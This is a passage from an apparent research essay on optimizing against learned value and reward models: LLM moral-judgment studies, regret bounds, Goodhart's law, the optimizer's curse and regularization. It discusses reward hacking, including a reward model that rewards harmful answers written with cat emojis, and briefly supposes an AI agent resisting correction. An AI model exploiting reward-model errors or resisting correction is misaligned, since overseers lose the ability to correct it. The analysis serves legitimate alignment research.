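The differences between human and model judgments followed a pattern. In one case, someone who is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth gives the excuse that the car is stolen. All the human judges and models rejected the excuse, but two of the three humans called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, whereas every model called it morally wrong. In cases of this type, people chose keeping promises more often than any other principle, while models chose it much less and put more weight on harm, respect and justice. A value model with the same tendency might give too little weight to the city's broken promise.

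This evidence is limited because a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict. Its real values could be closer to people's than its explanations suggest, or further away. The human judges also came from a pool of only five people, all with broadly Central European backgrounds.

Wu and Dreher (2026) found a sharper difference in their study of whistleblowing, *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*. They used a story about a physician who discovers fraudulent billing and either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Two groups of people (867 in total) and five models rated the physician's character and motives on a six-point scale.

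People rated the physician's character higher for reporting the fraud than for keeping quiet, and on average so did every model. But in the group that the researchers analyzed in most detail, people rated the physician who reported the fraud as no more eager to help others than one who kept quiet, and as somewhat more hostile toward colleagues. All five models rated the physician who reported it as more eager to help, by 0.65 to 3.52 points, and their hostility ratings showed no consistent change.

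Hostile motives also counted less against the physician's character for four of the five models than for people. The models therefore reached roughly the same verdict as people but judged the physician's character more favorably. They might give too much credit to someone who reported a colleague out of spite, although the study didn't include such a case.

### Why averaging several models may not remove the errors

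Averaging the scores of several models can reduce the effect of any one model's mistakes. This works well only if the models make different mistakes, because an overestimate by one then tends to cancel an underestimate by another.

Models seem to resemble each other more than people resemble each other. In Machidon and colleagues' cases of everyday wrongdoing, the three leading models had an overlap of .69 in the principles they chose, compared with .42 for people. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found something similar in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026), a study of how models weigh good and bad acts together.

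Researchers asked ten models from nine developers which of two people was morally better, collecting 29,134 choices in all. In some comparisons each person had done one thing, and in others each had done two. The researchers turned the choices into Elo ratings to check whether a model's rating of a person who had done two things was the sum of its ratings of the two acts. The sum explained 73 percent of the variation.

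The models also gave extra weight to extreme acts. Running into a burning building to save a stranger counted as an extreme virtue in the study, returning a lost wallet as a minor virtue, and punching a friend in an argument as a minor wrong. All ten models preferred people with one extreme virtue and one minor wrong to people with two minor virtues, even though the acts added up to nearly the same total. The average advantage was small, at 35 Elo points, which by the usual chess formula means that the people with the extreme virtue won about 55 percent of comparisons.

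Zhang and colleagues gave five comparisons of this kind to 25 people. All ten models favored the same person in each comparison, while individual people sided with the models only 62 percent of the time. A majority of people sided with the models in every comparison, but an AI that took the models' agreement as a sign of certainty would have missed how divided people were.

The same preference could affect how a model judges city plans, which combine many good and bad features. A value model that gives extra weight to extremes might favor a plan with one very large benefit and a few modest wrongs over a plan that is decent throughout. This is only a possibility, since the study was about people who had each done two acts.

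Stronger evidence of shared mistakes comes from the earlier rewording experiment. On the reworded items, GPT-4o-mini's ratings correlated with people's at .53 and a Llama model's at .64, but the two models' ratings correlated with each other at .80. Calculating from these three numbers, the models' ratings still correlate at about .7 after controlling for people's ratings. Although the two models came from different companies, they were largely wrong about the same items and in the same direction.

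A standard formula gives the effect on an average. If each of k models has a typical error of σ and the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ, then the typical error of the average is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

Suppose each model's typical error is 10 points. Averaging ten models cuts this to 3.2 points if their errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), but only to 8.5 if ρ = 0.7. At that correlation, adding more models cannot bring the error below 8.4. Schröder and colleagues chose their items to mislead models, so errors on ordinary cases may be smaller and less alike, and averaging is still worthwhile there. But if a plan's wording causes one model to misjudge it, several others are likely to misjudge it too.

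### Whether the judgments form a stable ranking

A value model gives each option one number, so it always produces a ranking. A chatbot that compares options two at a time may not produce one, because it might judge that A is worse than B, B is worse than C, and C is worse than A. In that case, none of the three is the best.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested for such cycles. They gave five models pairs of short stories in which someone violates a moral principle, such as loyalty, fairness or care for others, and asked which violation was worse. Each model judged 12 sets of pairs. In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's choices fitted a single ranking loosely, meaning it chose the higher-ranked option at least half the time. Only eight sets met a stricter standard of at least 90 percent. GPT-5.2 did best, meeting the loose standard in ten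 of its 12 sets and the strict one in six.

The order of the items in a pair had a large effect. In 26 of 30 comparisons, reversing it changed the ranking of the principles or the way the choices failed to form a ranking. People are subject to order effects too, but the order in which wrongs are presented doesn't affect how bad they are.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all 12 sets, four of the five models had a clear ranking. Physical harm was the worst violation and disloyalty the least bad, as most people in an earlier study also ranked them. The averaged rankings matched none of the individual sets, so the researchers regard them as an artifact of averaging. That may be too harsh, because averaging over the two orders of presentation removes a morally irrelevant influence, and a developer building a value model would have good reason to do it. Averaging over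 stories of different severity is harder to defend, because the right ranking may depend on how severe each violation is.

Some apparent instability in models' moral judgments has little to do with their values. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) reports that GPT-4o said yes to "Should I pull the lever?" only 14 percent of the time, but said yes 99 percent of the time when asked whether pulling the lever is morally permissible. GPT-4o mostly refused to answer the first question or gave no clear answer, apparently because it sounded like a request for advice about killing someone.

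Refusals don't explain every such change. In another version of the problem, the only way to save the five is to push a person off a bridge. GPT-4o-mini approved of pushing 7 percent of the time when asked "should I" and 92 percent when asked whether it was permissible. An act can be permissible without being what someone should do, but that difference hardly accounts for so large a change.

Himmelreich also found that GPT-4o's rate of saying yes to the original trolley question fell from 30 to 14 percent in nine days, although the model's version number hadn't changed. A change in OpenAI's safety filters may have caused the drop. A chatbot's answers reflect its developer's rules about what it may say as well as its moral judgment. Such rules would affect a value model that only produces scores less, so tests of chatbots may make models' moral judgments look less stable than they are.

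### New cases and cases found by a search

All these studies tested models from mid-2026 or earlier, and stronger ones have come out since. Wasson and colleagues also ran their five models without the step-by-step reasoning that many models can now do before answering, and other researchers have found that such reasoning can change the conclusion. Current models may well do better on the same tests.

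The tests are much easier than judging a city plan. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) surveys 69 papers on the moral competence of language models. Almost all of them used prepared cases that already pointed out the morally relevant facts. It counts only one paper that made models find those facts in a raw stream of information, and only three that tested whether models could tell that they needed to know more. In a real city plan, the important fact might be that a new road separates an elderly neighborhood from its clinic. The plan wouldn't state this, so the AI would have to work it out from maps and bus timetables.

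A case can be unfamiliar in two ways, and better models and more realistic cases would not remove the difference between them. It can be new but natural, meaning that it came up without anyone looking for a high score. Examples are the 72 scenarios that Dillion and colleagues wrote and a new kind of public transport that engineers invent. Or a search can pick the case out of an enormous number of possibilities because the value model rates it highly. Good results on natural cases show only that the model's average error is small.

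Such tests can easily miss rare errors. Suppose a value model badly overrates one plan in every 10,000. A test on 72 randomly chosen plans would have a 99 percent chance of containing none of them, and even a test on 464 would have a 95 percent chance. The model would look excellent, yet among a million candidate plans it would badly overrate about 100. Whether one of those would be chosen depends on how high they score compared with the plans that really are good.

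The reworded scenarios of Schröder and colleagues fall between the two kinds. The researchers designed each change to exploit a weakness they expected models to have, but they did not search for items that models would rate highly. With only 30 attempts, they found several errors of more than four points on a scale eight points long. This suggests that large errors were not hard to find in those models, even though they did well on natural cases. Dillion and colleagues say that their more favorable results do not cover changes designed to fool a model.

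In a direct test, an AI would search a very large number of plans or situations for the ones that a value model rates highest, and people would then judge those results. None of the studies of moral judgment described here included such a test, although researchers have run similar experiments on reward models.

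## What it takes for an accurate model to have a good maximum

Premise 3 is that a search for the highest score returns a case in which the value model is accurate. Whether that follows from the model's general accuracy depends on how one measures accuracy. If the model's largest error is small, the highest-scoring plan will be nearly the best one, however hard the AI searches, but that plan can still be disastrous if only the average error is small.

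### Small errors on every option

Suppose the value model is never wrong by more than e points about any plan the AI could choose. Let c be the plan with the highest score and b the plan that is really best. Then:

1. V(c) ≥ U(c) − e, because the model overrates c by at most e.
2. U(c) ≥ U(b), because c has the highest score.
3. U(b) ≥ V(b) − e, because the model underrates b by at most e.

Together these give V(c) ≥ V(b) − 2e, so the regret is at most 2e. A city whose model is always within 3 points of the truth would get a plan within 6 points of the best one. The proof doesn't depend on the search method or the number of plans, so the bound is the same whether there are a million plans or a 360-digit number of them. In this sense, a sufficiently accurate model makes strong optimization harmless.

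*Pessimistic Off-Policy Multi-Objective Optimization* (2023) includes a sharper bound, in which the regret is at most the model's error on the best option plus its error on the chosen one. In the original city example, the model overrated the chosen plan by 25 points and underrated the best plan, worth 90 points, by 2, so the bound was 27 points and the actual regret was 20. The sharper bound is hard to use because nobody knows in advance which plan will win, so the model has to be accurate about every plan that might.

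The error also has to be small compared with the differences between plans. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that two reward functions that hardly vary can be very close together and still rank everything in opposite orders. If every available plan is worth between 88 and 90, a model that is always within 1 point could pick the worst of them. The city would lose only 2 points, but that is the most the search could have gained. To allow for this, Skalse and colleagues developed a distance between reward functions that ignores differences that never affect which policy is better and rescales both functions before comparing them. They proved that this distance gives upper and lower bounds on the worst possible regret, so it measures the kind of accuracy that premise 3 needs. But calculating it requires the true reward function, which nobody has for human values.

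Errors can do more damage when an AI makes a long series of decisions. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, discuss a guarantee that small errors in estimates of long-run value cannot lead to arbitrarily bad performance. A standard form, given in *Upper bounds on policy loss*, limits the loss in performance to 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest error, where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later results count. With γ = 0.99 the multiplier is 198, so an error of a tenth of a point could lower performance by almost 20 points, though this limit is probably looser than it needs to be.

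The main difficulty is that a learned model rarely comes with a limit on its largest error. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) considered defining a good proxy as one that is never off by more than a fixed amount, but rejected the idea because in many realistic cases of reward hacking, the proxy is wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in some states.

### Small errors on average

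Suppose a city has two value models to choose from, and a million possible plans:

| Plans | True value | Model A's score | Model B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 999,998 ordinary plans | 80 or less | exactly right | 3 points too high or too low |
| The best plan | 90 | 90 | 87 |
| A disastrous plan | 5 | 95 | 8 |

Model A's average error is 0.00009 points, more than 30,000 times smaller than model B's. Model A also ranks at least 99.9998 percent of pairs of plans correctly. Yet an AI that searches all one million plans with model A picks the disaster, while an AI that searches them with model B picks the best plan.

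Model A would do very well in a weak search, because a random sample of a thousand plans has only one chance in a thousand of including the disastrous one. Whether a model is safe therefore depends partly on how strong the search is.

Huang and colleagues quantified this effect for best-of-n with a limit on regret that has two parts. One shrinks as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The other grows in proportion to √n × ε, where ε is the root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error). A case with a probability of 1 in n will probably turn up among n draws, and the error on it can be as large as √n × ε without raising the average squared error above ε². Model A's root-mean-square error is 0.09 points, so for n = 1,000,000, √n × ε is 1,000 × 0.09 = 90 points, which equals the model's error on the disastrous plan.

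Huang and colleagues also proved that regret grows about this fast in some cases, though it needn't in all of them. Afrin and Shihab (2026) show in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that if large errors are as rare as under a bell curve with variance v, the average regret from searching K candidates is at most 2√(2v log K). For a million candidates and a typical error of 1 point, this bound is about 10.5 points.

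A low average error would be more reassuring if large errors couldn't be isolated. *Convex Regression at Scale* (2026) uses the fact that if the error changes only gradually between similar cases, a large error must extend to many neighboring cases and so raise the average. This guarantee gets weaker as the number of features needed to describe a plan grows. Suppose an error spreads over a fifth of the range of every feature. With two features, it affects 4 percent of possible plans, but with 20 it affects about one in 100 trillion.

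Errors can also change abruptly. In the scenario about the elder's beard, changing "shame" to "shave" raised GPT-4o-mini's error from about 1 point to more than 4.

### How low the average error must be

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, worked out when a low average error is enough. In their setup, people train a reward model on a collection of cases, each an action in a particular situation. An AI then adopts the policy that earns the most reward according to the model. The researchers express error as a fraction of the range of true rewards, and regret on a scale from 0 for the best possible policy to 1 for the worst.

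In a summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri explains that its central definition concerns the data distribution, which is how often each case comes up in the training data. Given a limit ε on the average error and a limit L on the regret, the data distribution is *safe* if every reward model with an average error of at most ε on it leads to a regret below L. A single possible reward model that breaks this rule makes the distribution unsafe, even if training would almost never produce that model.

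The first theorem supports the optimists. If every case has some chance of appearing in the data, then for any regret limit above zero there is an average error low enough to make the distribution safe. A case with probability p and an error of size d contributes p × d to the average error, so if the average error is at most ε, d can't be larger than ε/p. Making ε small enough therefore forces every error to be small, and an argument like the 2e proof then shows that regret stays below the limit.

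The catch is how small ε must be. Fluri and colleagues proved that a distribution is safe if

ε < s × p × L / √2

where p is now the probability of the rarest case. The scale factor s depends on how much the AI discounts later rewards and how much policies differ in total reward, and it is never more than 1. Take s = 1, an allowed regret of 0.1, and a rarest case with a probability of one in a million. The average error must then be below about 7 in 100 million. On the city's scale from 0 to 100, that is 0.000007 points. A better proof wouldn't help much, because the researchers showed that their limit is within a factor of √2 of the best possible one.

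GPT-5's ratings of moral scenarios were typically off by about one point on an eight-point scale, which, as a fraction of the scale, is nearly two million times the allowed error. One in a million is also a high estimate for the probability of the rarest case. If every complete plan for Zheng and colleagues' community counted as a case, the rarest would have a probability of at most about 10^−360.

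Confirming that a model met the requirement would also be hard. People would have to judge about three million randomly drawn cases to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a one-in-a-million case at least once.

### When the data leave room for a bad policy

Fluri and colleagues also proved a partial converse. If some policy has a regret of at least L, and the cases it leads to make up less than a fraction ε of the training data, then the data distribution is unsafe. A reward model could be correct everywhere else but assign the maximum reward to every case this policy leads to. Its average error would still be below ε because those cases are so rare in the data, yet the bad policy would score as high as any other.

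Lukas Fluri gives the example of a chatbot that learns to refuse requests for help building a bomb. Its reward model gives low scores to harmful answers in ordinary English. But the training data are unlikely to include harmful answers in which a cat emoji replaces every space. A reward model could give such answers a high score with almost no effect on its average error, and a policy trained on it could learn to write them.

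Adding cat-emoji answers to the data would fix that one problem, but there may be too many others. With an error limit of ε, no data distribution is safe if there are at least 1/ε bad policies and no two of them lead to the same case. If the limit is 1 percent, a hundred such policies are enough. The probabilities of all the cases add up to 1, so for at least one of the hundred policies, the cases it leads to must make up 1 percent or less of the data, however people collect it. Fluri argues that this situation is plausible for a chatbot because a harmful answer can be written in many languages and styles.

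The researchers found an exact test for whether a distribution is safe when the AI optimizes without restraint, but the test requires the true reward function, as does the distance developed by Skalse and colleagues.

### Staying close to ordinary behavior

Developers usually limit how far a chatbot maximizes its reward model by adding a penalty for drifting from a reference policy, such as the chatbot before this stage of training. This is called regularization.

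Fluri and colleagues proved similar results for regularized training. If the data cover every case and the reference policy leaves room for improvement, a low enough average error guarantees that the trained policy is better than the reference policy. But if the data contain too few of the cases that a worst possible policy leads to, some reward model with a low average error produces high regret. For the usual way of training chatbots, with a penalty based on the KL divergence, they proved separately that the data are unsafe if, for every prompt, some bad answer is sufficiently unlikely under the reference policy.

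That may seem surprising, since the penalty exists to discourage unlikely answers. A formula in Huang and colleagues' paper helps to explain it. With the KL penalty, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

(probability under the reference policy) × exp(U/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a harmful answer has a one-in-a-million chance under the reference policy, and every other answer scores 0. A score of about 18β is enough to make the harmful answer 99 percent of the chatbot's output. Because the answer is so rare in the reference data, an error of that size adds only about 0.00002β to the average.

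A cap on the scores would change this. If no answer could score more than 10β above the rest, the harmful answer would make up only about 2 percent of the output. A strong penalty with capped scores can therefore protect against a rare enough error.

Laidlaw and colleagues found a more useful guarantee by measuring distance from the reference policy in a different way, with the chi-squared divergence (χ²). It grows much faster than the KL divergence when a policy favors things that the reference policy rarely does. Let r be the correlation between U and V under the reference policy, and measure gains over that policy in standard deviations. Then

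gain in V ≥ (gain in U − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

For best-of-n, χ² is roughly n/2. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and r is .99. With 100 candidates, U rises by 2.5 standard deviations on average, and the formula guarantees that V rises by at least 1.5. With 1,000 candidates, the guaranteed gain in V is only 0.1, and with a million there is no guaranteed gain. If r is .95, close to the correlation between models' and people's moral ratings in several of the earlier studies, the guaranteed gain falls to zero at about 140 candidates.

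V may keep rising past those points, because the formula allows for the worst case. Laidlaw and colleagues also tested the approach in five settings, including simulated traffic control and chatbot training. In all five, the policy ended up worse than the reference policy when trained without regularization and better when trained with the chi-squared penalty. They report results for the penalty strength that worked best according to the true reward, which a developer normally can't measure.

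This protection limits how hard the AI can search. If the reference policy would almost never produce the best plan, a penalty for unusual plans will tend to rule it out. Huang and colleagues proved that this problem is partly unavoidable. Their regularized method has a guarantee that doesn't get worse as n grows, but any method can, in some cases, lose at least a quarter of √C × ε compared with a policy it is trying to match. When that policy always chooses one particular plan, C is 1 divided by the plan's probability under the reference policy. For a one-in-a-million plan and model A's root-mean-square error of 0.09 points, the possible loss is more than 22 points.

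### Whether real training produces such errors

These are worst-case results. A distribution counts as unsafe if a bad reward model *exists* for it, and the theorems don't give the probability that training would produce that model. Lukas Fluri acknowledges this, and adds that deep learning often does better than the worst case and that nobody yet knows how far these failures explain the errors seen in practice. He calls the results "weak evidence" that current alignment techniques aren't ready for high-stakes use.

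He does suggest that the result for chatbot training answers part of this objection, since it takes account of how developers actually train chatbots. But it answers only a small part, because the theorem shows only that a bad reward model could fit the data, not that a neural network would learn it.

Optimists can reasonably reply that training doesn't produce adversarially chosen errors. A network that has learned to give low scores to harmful answers in 50 languages will probably do the same in the next one. The bad reward models in the proofs are right about almost everything but completely wrong about one arbitrary set of cases, and there is no particular reason to expect a network to learn such a pattern.

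The reply works well against the claim that disaster is inevitable, but it concerns only which errors remain after training. The search then favors plans that the network overestimates. Premise 3 holds only if no error makes a bad plan score higher than the best good one. Even rare or accidental errors can violate this condition, which becomes harder to meet as the number of plans grows.

A better version of the reply applies to one kind of search. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies policy gradient methods, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models, which adjust a policy according to the outputs it already tends to produce. The paper proves that if a reward model is wrong only about outputs that are very unlikely at the start, training against it gives almost the same policy as training against the true reward. In the cat-emoji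 example, the chatbot might never write such an answer during training, so it would never learn that the answer earns a high score.

This protection lasts for a limited time, because the longer training runs, the less likely the misjudged outputs must be at the start. The requirement tightens exponentially, and in the simplest version of the formula, going from one unit of training time to two makes it about 22,000 times stricter. The proof also assumes a single prompt and a policy much simpler than a modern language model. The mechanism that keeps a policy from finding the model's worst mistakes also makes it hard to find good outputs that are unlikely at the start, so the policy may never find the best plans.

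Shang and colleagues also showed that some errors help. A policy can get stuck producing mediocre outputs for a long time, and a reward model that underrates those outputs can push it toward better ones. When the researchers measured a reward model's accuracy with more weight on the errors their theory identified as harmful, accuracy usually predicted better how well a language model trained with that reward model would perform, though the correlation was still sometimes weak. The damage an error does depends on whether the search reaches it, and an average over all cases doesn't account for this.

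### The case for a limit on optimization

Some researchers conclude that developers should restrict how far they optimize AI systems at all. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, make the argument for general-purpose AI in five steps:

1. Training never produces a system that perfectly satisfies its objective, because data, computing power and the size of the model are all limited.
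2. The objective itself never fully captures what the developers want.
3. Under strong optimization, such gaps plausibly lead to the harmful form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization makes things worse.
4. Nobody can tell in advance where that point lies.
5. Developers therefore need a principled limit on optimization, especially since a capable AI agent might resist correction and make the failure irreversible.

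Steps 1 and 2 are very likely true, but they establish only that *some* error exists. Model B's scores were off by 3 points for every plan, and it still gave the best one the highest score. The argument therefore depends on step 3, which must show that the errors are of a dangerous kind.

For that step, Maier and colleagues rely on theorems by El-Mhamdi and Hoang and by Majka and El-Mhamdi, which they read as showing that the outcome gets worse as the errors become more heavy-tailed (extreme errors become much more common than under a bell curve) compared with the true values. The theorems support a more qualified conclusion. Majka and El-Mhamdi proved that V keeps rising as selection on U gets stricter if true values and errors both follow bell curves and true values vary more, even when errors are correlated with true values. They demonstrated their strong form of Goodhart's law, in which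 V falls to its minimum, in one constructed example with heavy-tailed errors that tend to be largest where V is smallest. In that example, V fell faster when the errors were less heavy-tailed. The outcome therefore depends on which options the model overrates as well as on how common large errors are.

Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems cover only specific distributions. They call the harmful outcome a "plausible default" because human preferences have many aspects that an objective leaves out, and errors can grow along any of them. This worry is reasonable, and a bounded scale adds to it because only bad plans can be overrated by the largest amounts. A plan worth 5 out of 100 can be overrated by 95 points, but a plan worth 90 can be overrated by only 10.

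Maier and colleagues say that nobody can know how the errors are distributed, because nobody can write down the true goal. If that is right, nobody can know that the distribution is dangerous either. Ignorance is a reason for caution, especially when a mistake might be permanent, but it doesn't make the harmful outcome likely.

Step 4 is partly right. Huang and colleagues also say that it may be impossible in practice to know how many candidates are too many, particularly for a single prompt. But developers don't have to know the limit in advance if they can increase the number of candidates gradually. A city could search a hundred plans, then a thousand, and have people examine each winner before going further. This works if people can recognize a bad plan before anyone carries it out. It would fail in the situation that worries Maier and colleagues most, where an AI agent resists correction.

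For step 5, Maier and colleagues suggest stopping training early to leave a safety margin, or limiting the model's capacity. But nobody can tell whether the margin is wide enough without knowing where the danger begins. Applying either measure to the value model could also backfire, because a smaller or less thoroughly trained value model would probably make more errors.

A better limit would restrict how hard the AI searches and leave the value model free to improve. People could set this limit using Laidlaw and colleagues' formula. They would measure how well the model's scores correlate with their own judgments of ordinary plans, then let the AI search only as far as that correlation guarantees an improvement. With a correlation of .99, the city could choose among about a thousand plans. It would need a correlation of about .99998 to choose among a million with the same guarantee.

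## How choosing the highest score selects for error

Laidlaw and colleagues' formula gives a minimum gain whatever the errors look like, but how well a search usually turns out depends on how the errors vary from plan to plan. Under very few assumptions, even a value model with no general tendency to overrate plans will on average overrate the plan it ranks first.

### The winner's curse and the optimizer's curse

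The effect is best known from auctions. Suppose ten oil companies bid for a drilling site that is worth $100 million to any of them. Each company's estimate is unbiased, or right on average, with a standard deviation of $20 million. If every company bids its estimate, the company with the largest overestimate wins. The highest estimate averages about $131 million, so the winner overpays by about $31 million on average. Capen, Clapp and Campbell described this problem, the winner's curse, in a petroleum journal in 1971.

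Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that a single decision-maker who compares several options faces the same problem. They imagined options that are all worth exactly 0, and unbiased estimates whose errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85 with three options, 1.03 with four, and 1.54 with ten. Someone who always picks the option with the highest estimate will therefore be disappointed on average, even though each estimate is unbiased.

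Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof for any number of options. Let c be the option with the highest score and b the option that is really best. Then:

1. U(c) − V(c) ≥ U(c) − V(b), because b is worth at least as much as c.
2. U(c) − V(b) ≥ U(b) − V(b), because c has the highest score.

The last quantity, U(b) − V(b), is the error on the best option. This error averages zero because the estimates are unbiased, so the average error on the chosen option can't be negative. The proof doesn't require the errors to be independent of one another or to follow a bell curve.

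Disappointment is different from regret. When all three options are worth 0, the decision-maker is disappointed on average but loses nothing, whichever one they choose. If the options are worth −1, 0 and 1, the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73 percent of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54. With gaps of 3 instead of 1, the figures are 98 percent and 0.07. (The original paper gave much smaller disappointments, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected after finding a mistake in their simulation.) In these examples, the average disappointment shrinks as the differences in value between the options grow.

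Errors shared by all the options do less damage, because they may leave the ranking unchanged. Smith and Winkler give the example of several ways to develop one oil field, which all depend on the same estimate of how much oil it holds.

Even an accurate model can lead to the winner's curse. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) discusses policies learned from data, such as rules for matching refugees with places to live. Optimizing against a model that predicts outcomes can produce a policy whose predicted value is far above its true value, even if the model is highly accurate on its training data. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) reports that researchers in this field usually use a model to estimate how much their policies would help. The estimated gains can be illusory even if the data come from a randomized trial.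 Some researchers defend the practice because their model is accurate, stable or calibrated, or because they trained a separate evaluation model on held-out data, but none of these is enough to rule out the problem.

One method that works is to evaluate the policy on real outcomes that weren't used to choose it, giving more weight to cases where people happened to receive what the policy would have assigned. A city can't do this for a plan unlike anything built before.

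### Goodhart's Curse

Yudkowsky combined the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law and called the result Goodhart's Curse. Suppose people try to give an AI their values, V, and it ends up with a slightly different value model, U. A hard search for high U will tend to find options where U is higher than V. A large overestimate is one way for an option to get a high score, so this can happen even if the AI isn't hostile or looking for loopholes. Searching more options gives the AI more chances to find a large overestimate.

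The search also favors options whose estimates are unreliable. Yudkowsky's example has ten options. Five are worth 10 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 2. The other five are worth −20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 100. All ten estimates are unbiased, and the chance that a bad option wins works out as follows:

1. The highest-scoring good option scores about 12.3 on average.
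2. To beat that, a bad option needs an error of at least +32.3, about a third of its standard deviation. The chance of this is about 37 percent.
3. The chance that all five bad options fall short is 0.63 to the fifth power, or about 10 percent.

A bad option therefore wins about nine times in ten. Its winning score averages about 108, although its true value is −20. The winner's true value averages −17, compared with −5 for an option picked at random, so the search does harm here even though every estimate is right on average.

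A much more accurate value model can still favor bad options when there are enough options to choose from. The scores in this example have a correlation of only about .2 with true value, but reducing the standard deviation for the bad options from 100 to 10 raises the correlation to .9. A bad option then gets the highest score only about once in 300 tries when there are five options of each kind, but practically every time when there are half a million of each, because the best score is about 27 among the bad options and about 19.5 among the good ones.

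The problem in both versions is that the errors are larger for bad options than for good ones. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate toward a prior expectation, more strongly when the estimate is noisier, but this requires the AI to know which of its estimates are noisy.

### When amplified error does no harm

The result is very different when errors are equally large for good and bad options. Suppose V and the error are independent, so knowing one gives no information about the other. Each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an AI picks the highest-scoring of a million options.

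The best of a million draws from such a bell curve averages about 4.9, so the best available option has a true value of about 4.9 on average. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives a simple upper limit on this average for N draws, √(2 ln N), which is 5.3 for a million. Scores vary more than true values because they also include error. Their standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41, so the highest score averages 1.41 × 4.9, or about 6.9. Value and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so each makes up about half of the winning score.

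The winner is therefore worth about 3.4, which is half its score and 1.4 less than the best option. The search has greatly amplified the error, but its pick is still much better than a random one, which would be worth 0.

In this setting, the AI gets a fraction r of the greatest possible gain, where r is the correlation between U and V. Here r is only .71. If r were .99, the winner would be worth about 4.8 out of a possible 4.9, although Laidlaw and colleagues' worst-case formula does not guarantee any gain for a search this large.

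Independence isn't essential as long as V and the error together form a two-dimensional bell curve. Let a be the variance of V, b the variance of the error, and c their covariance, which is positive if better options tend to have larger errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi proved that when an AI keeps only options that score above a high threshold m, their average true value is roughly

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × m

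With a = b = 1 and c = 0, this gives half of m, as in the example. If V varies more than the error, a + c is positive, which is why V keeps rising in the result described earlier.

### Heavy and light tails

Errors needn't follow a bell curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed that what happens under very strong selection depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. In symbols, for every t > 0,

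e^(tx) × P(error > x) → ∞ as x grows

Otherwise it is light-tailed, as a bell curve is.

An option can score 10 with a value V of 5 and an error of 5, or with a value of 0 and an error of 10. If V and the error both follow a standard bell curve, the first combination is about 70 billion times as likely as the second, so high-scoring options tend to have a lot of both. If both are instead heavy-tailed, with probabilities proportional to e^(−√|x|), the second combination is nearly four times as likely as the first, so a high score usually comes almost entirely from value or almost entirely from error. The one with the heavier tail is the more likely source.

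Kwa and colleagues proved two results about how the average V of options that score above a threshold changes as the threshold rises. For both, they assumed that V and the error are independent.

- **Light-tailed error.** Suppose that the chance of an error above t + 1 becomes negligible compared with the chance of one above t. If V has a finite average and no upper limit, the average V of the selected options rises without limit.
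- **Heavy-tailed error.** Suppose that the error is heavy-tailed in a slightly stronger sense, and that V's tail is lighter by more than a factor of t. The average V of the selected options then falls back to the average for all options, as if there had been no selection.

If V has the heavier tail by that margin, the roles are reversed and extreme scores come almost entirely from value.

Heavy-tailed errors can make a search fail even if the value model is very accurate on ordinary options. Suppose that V follows a standard bell curve and that the chance of an error above x is (0.1/x)³ for any x above 0.1. One error in a thousand is then larger than 1, and one in a million is larger than 10. The correlation between U and V is .996. The table compares these errors with bell-curve errors that give the same correlation.

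| Options searched | Value of the best option | Value of the winner, bell-curve errors | Value of the winner, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand | 3.2 | 3.2 | about 3 |
| A million | 4.9 | 4.8 | about 0.4 |
| A billion | 6.1 | 6.1 | about 0.04 |

A developer who tested both models on a thousand options would see little difference between them. With a million options, one model would find nearly the best option, while the other would do little better than chance.

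For errors with this kind of tail, when V is spread evenly over a fixed range, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest as a rule of thumb that selecting a smaller fraction of options than √(1/r² − 1) can be counterproductive. With r = .9, that means keeping at least the top 49 percent, and with r = .99, at least the top 14 percent. Selecting only the top 1 percent safely would take a correlation of .99995. This threshold is roughly where further selection starts to lower V, which can happen long before the selected options become as poor as random ones.

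Kwa and colleagues call V's fall back to its average "catastrophic Goodhart", although the outcome is only as bad as not optimizing. If the error is independent of V, selection can't make the average outcome worse than that, because an option with any given error passes the threshold only if its V is high enough, and requiring a minimum V can only raise the average.

Whether an average option is acceptable depends on the set of options. If a competent planner drew up the million city plans, an average one would probably produce a decent place to live, but if an AI were choosing among all the physically possible ways to rearrange a city, an average one would leave it in rubble.

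### How much depends on independence

The reassuring result breaks down easily without independence. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V follows a standard bell curve. For ordinary options, with V between −1 and 1, the error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. For all other options the model is exactly right. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every value of V, yet V doesn't rise without limit. To score 10, an exceptional option must really be worth 10, which is fantastically rare, while an ordinary option only needs a large error. Nearly all the top scorers are therefore ordinary. (Kwa and colleagues put the limit of V at 0. It should be 1, because options near the top of the ordinary range need slightly smaller errors, but V stops rising either way.)

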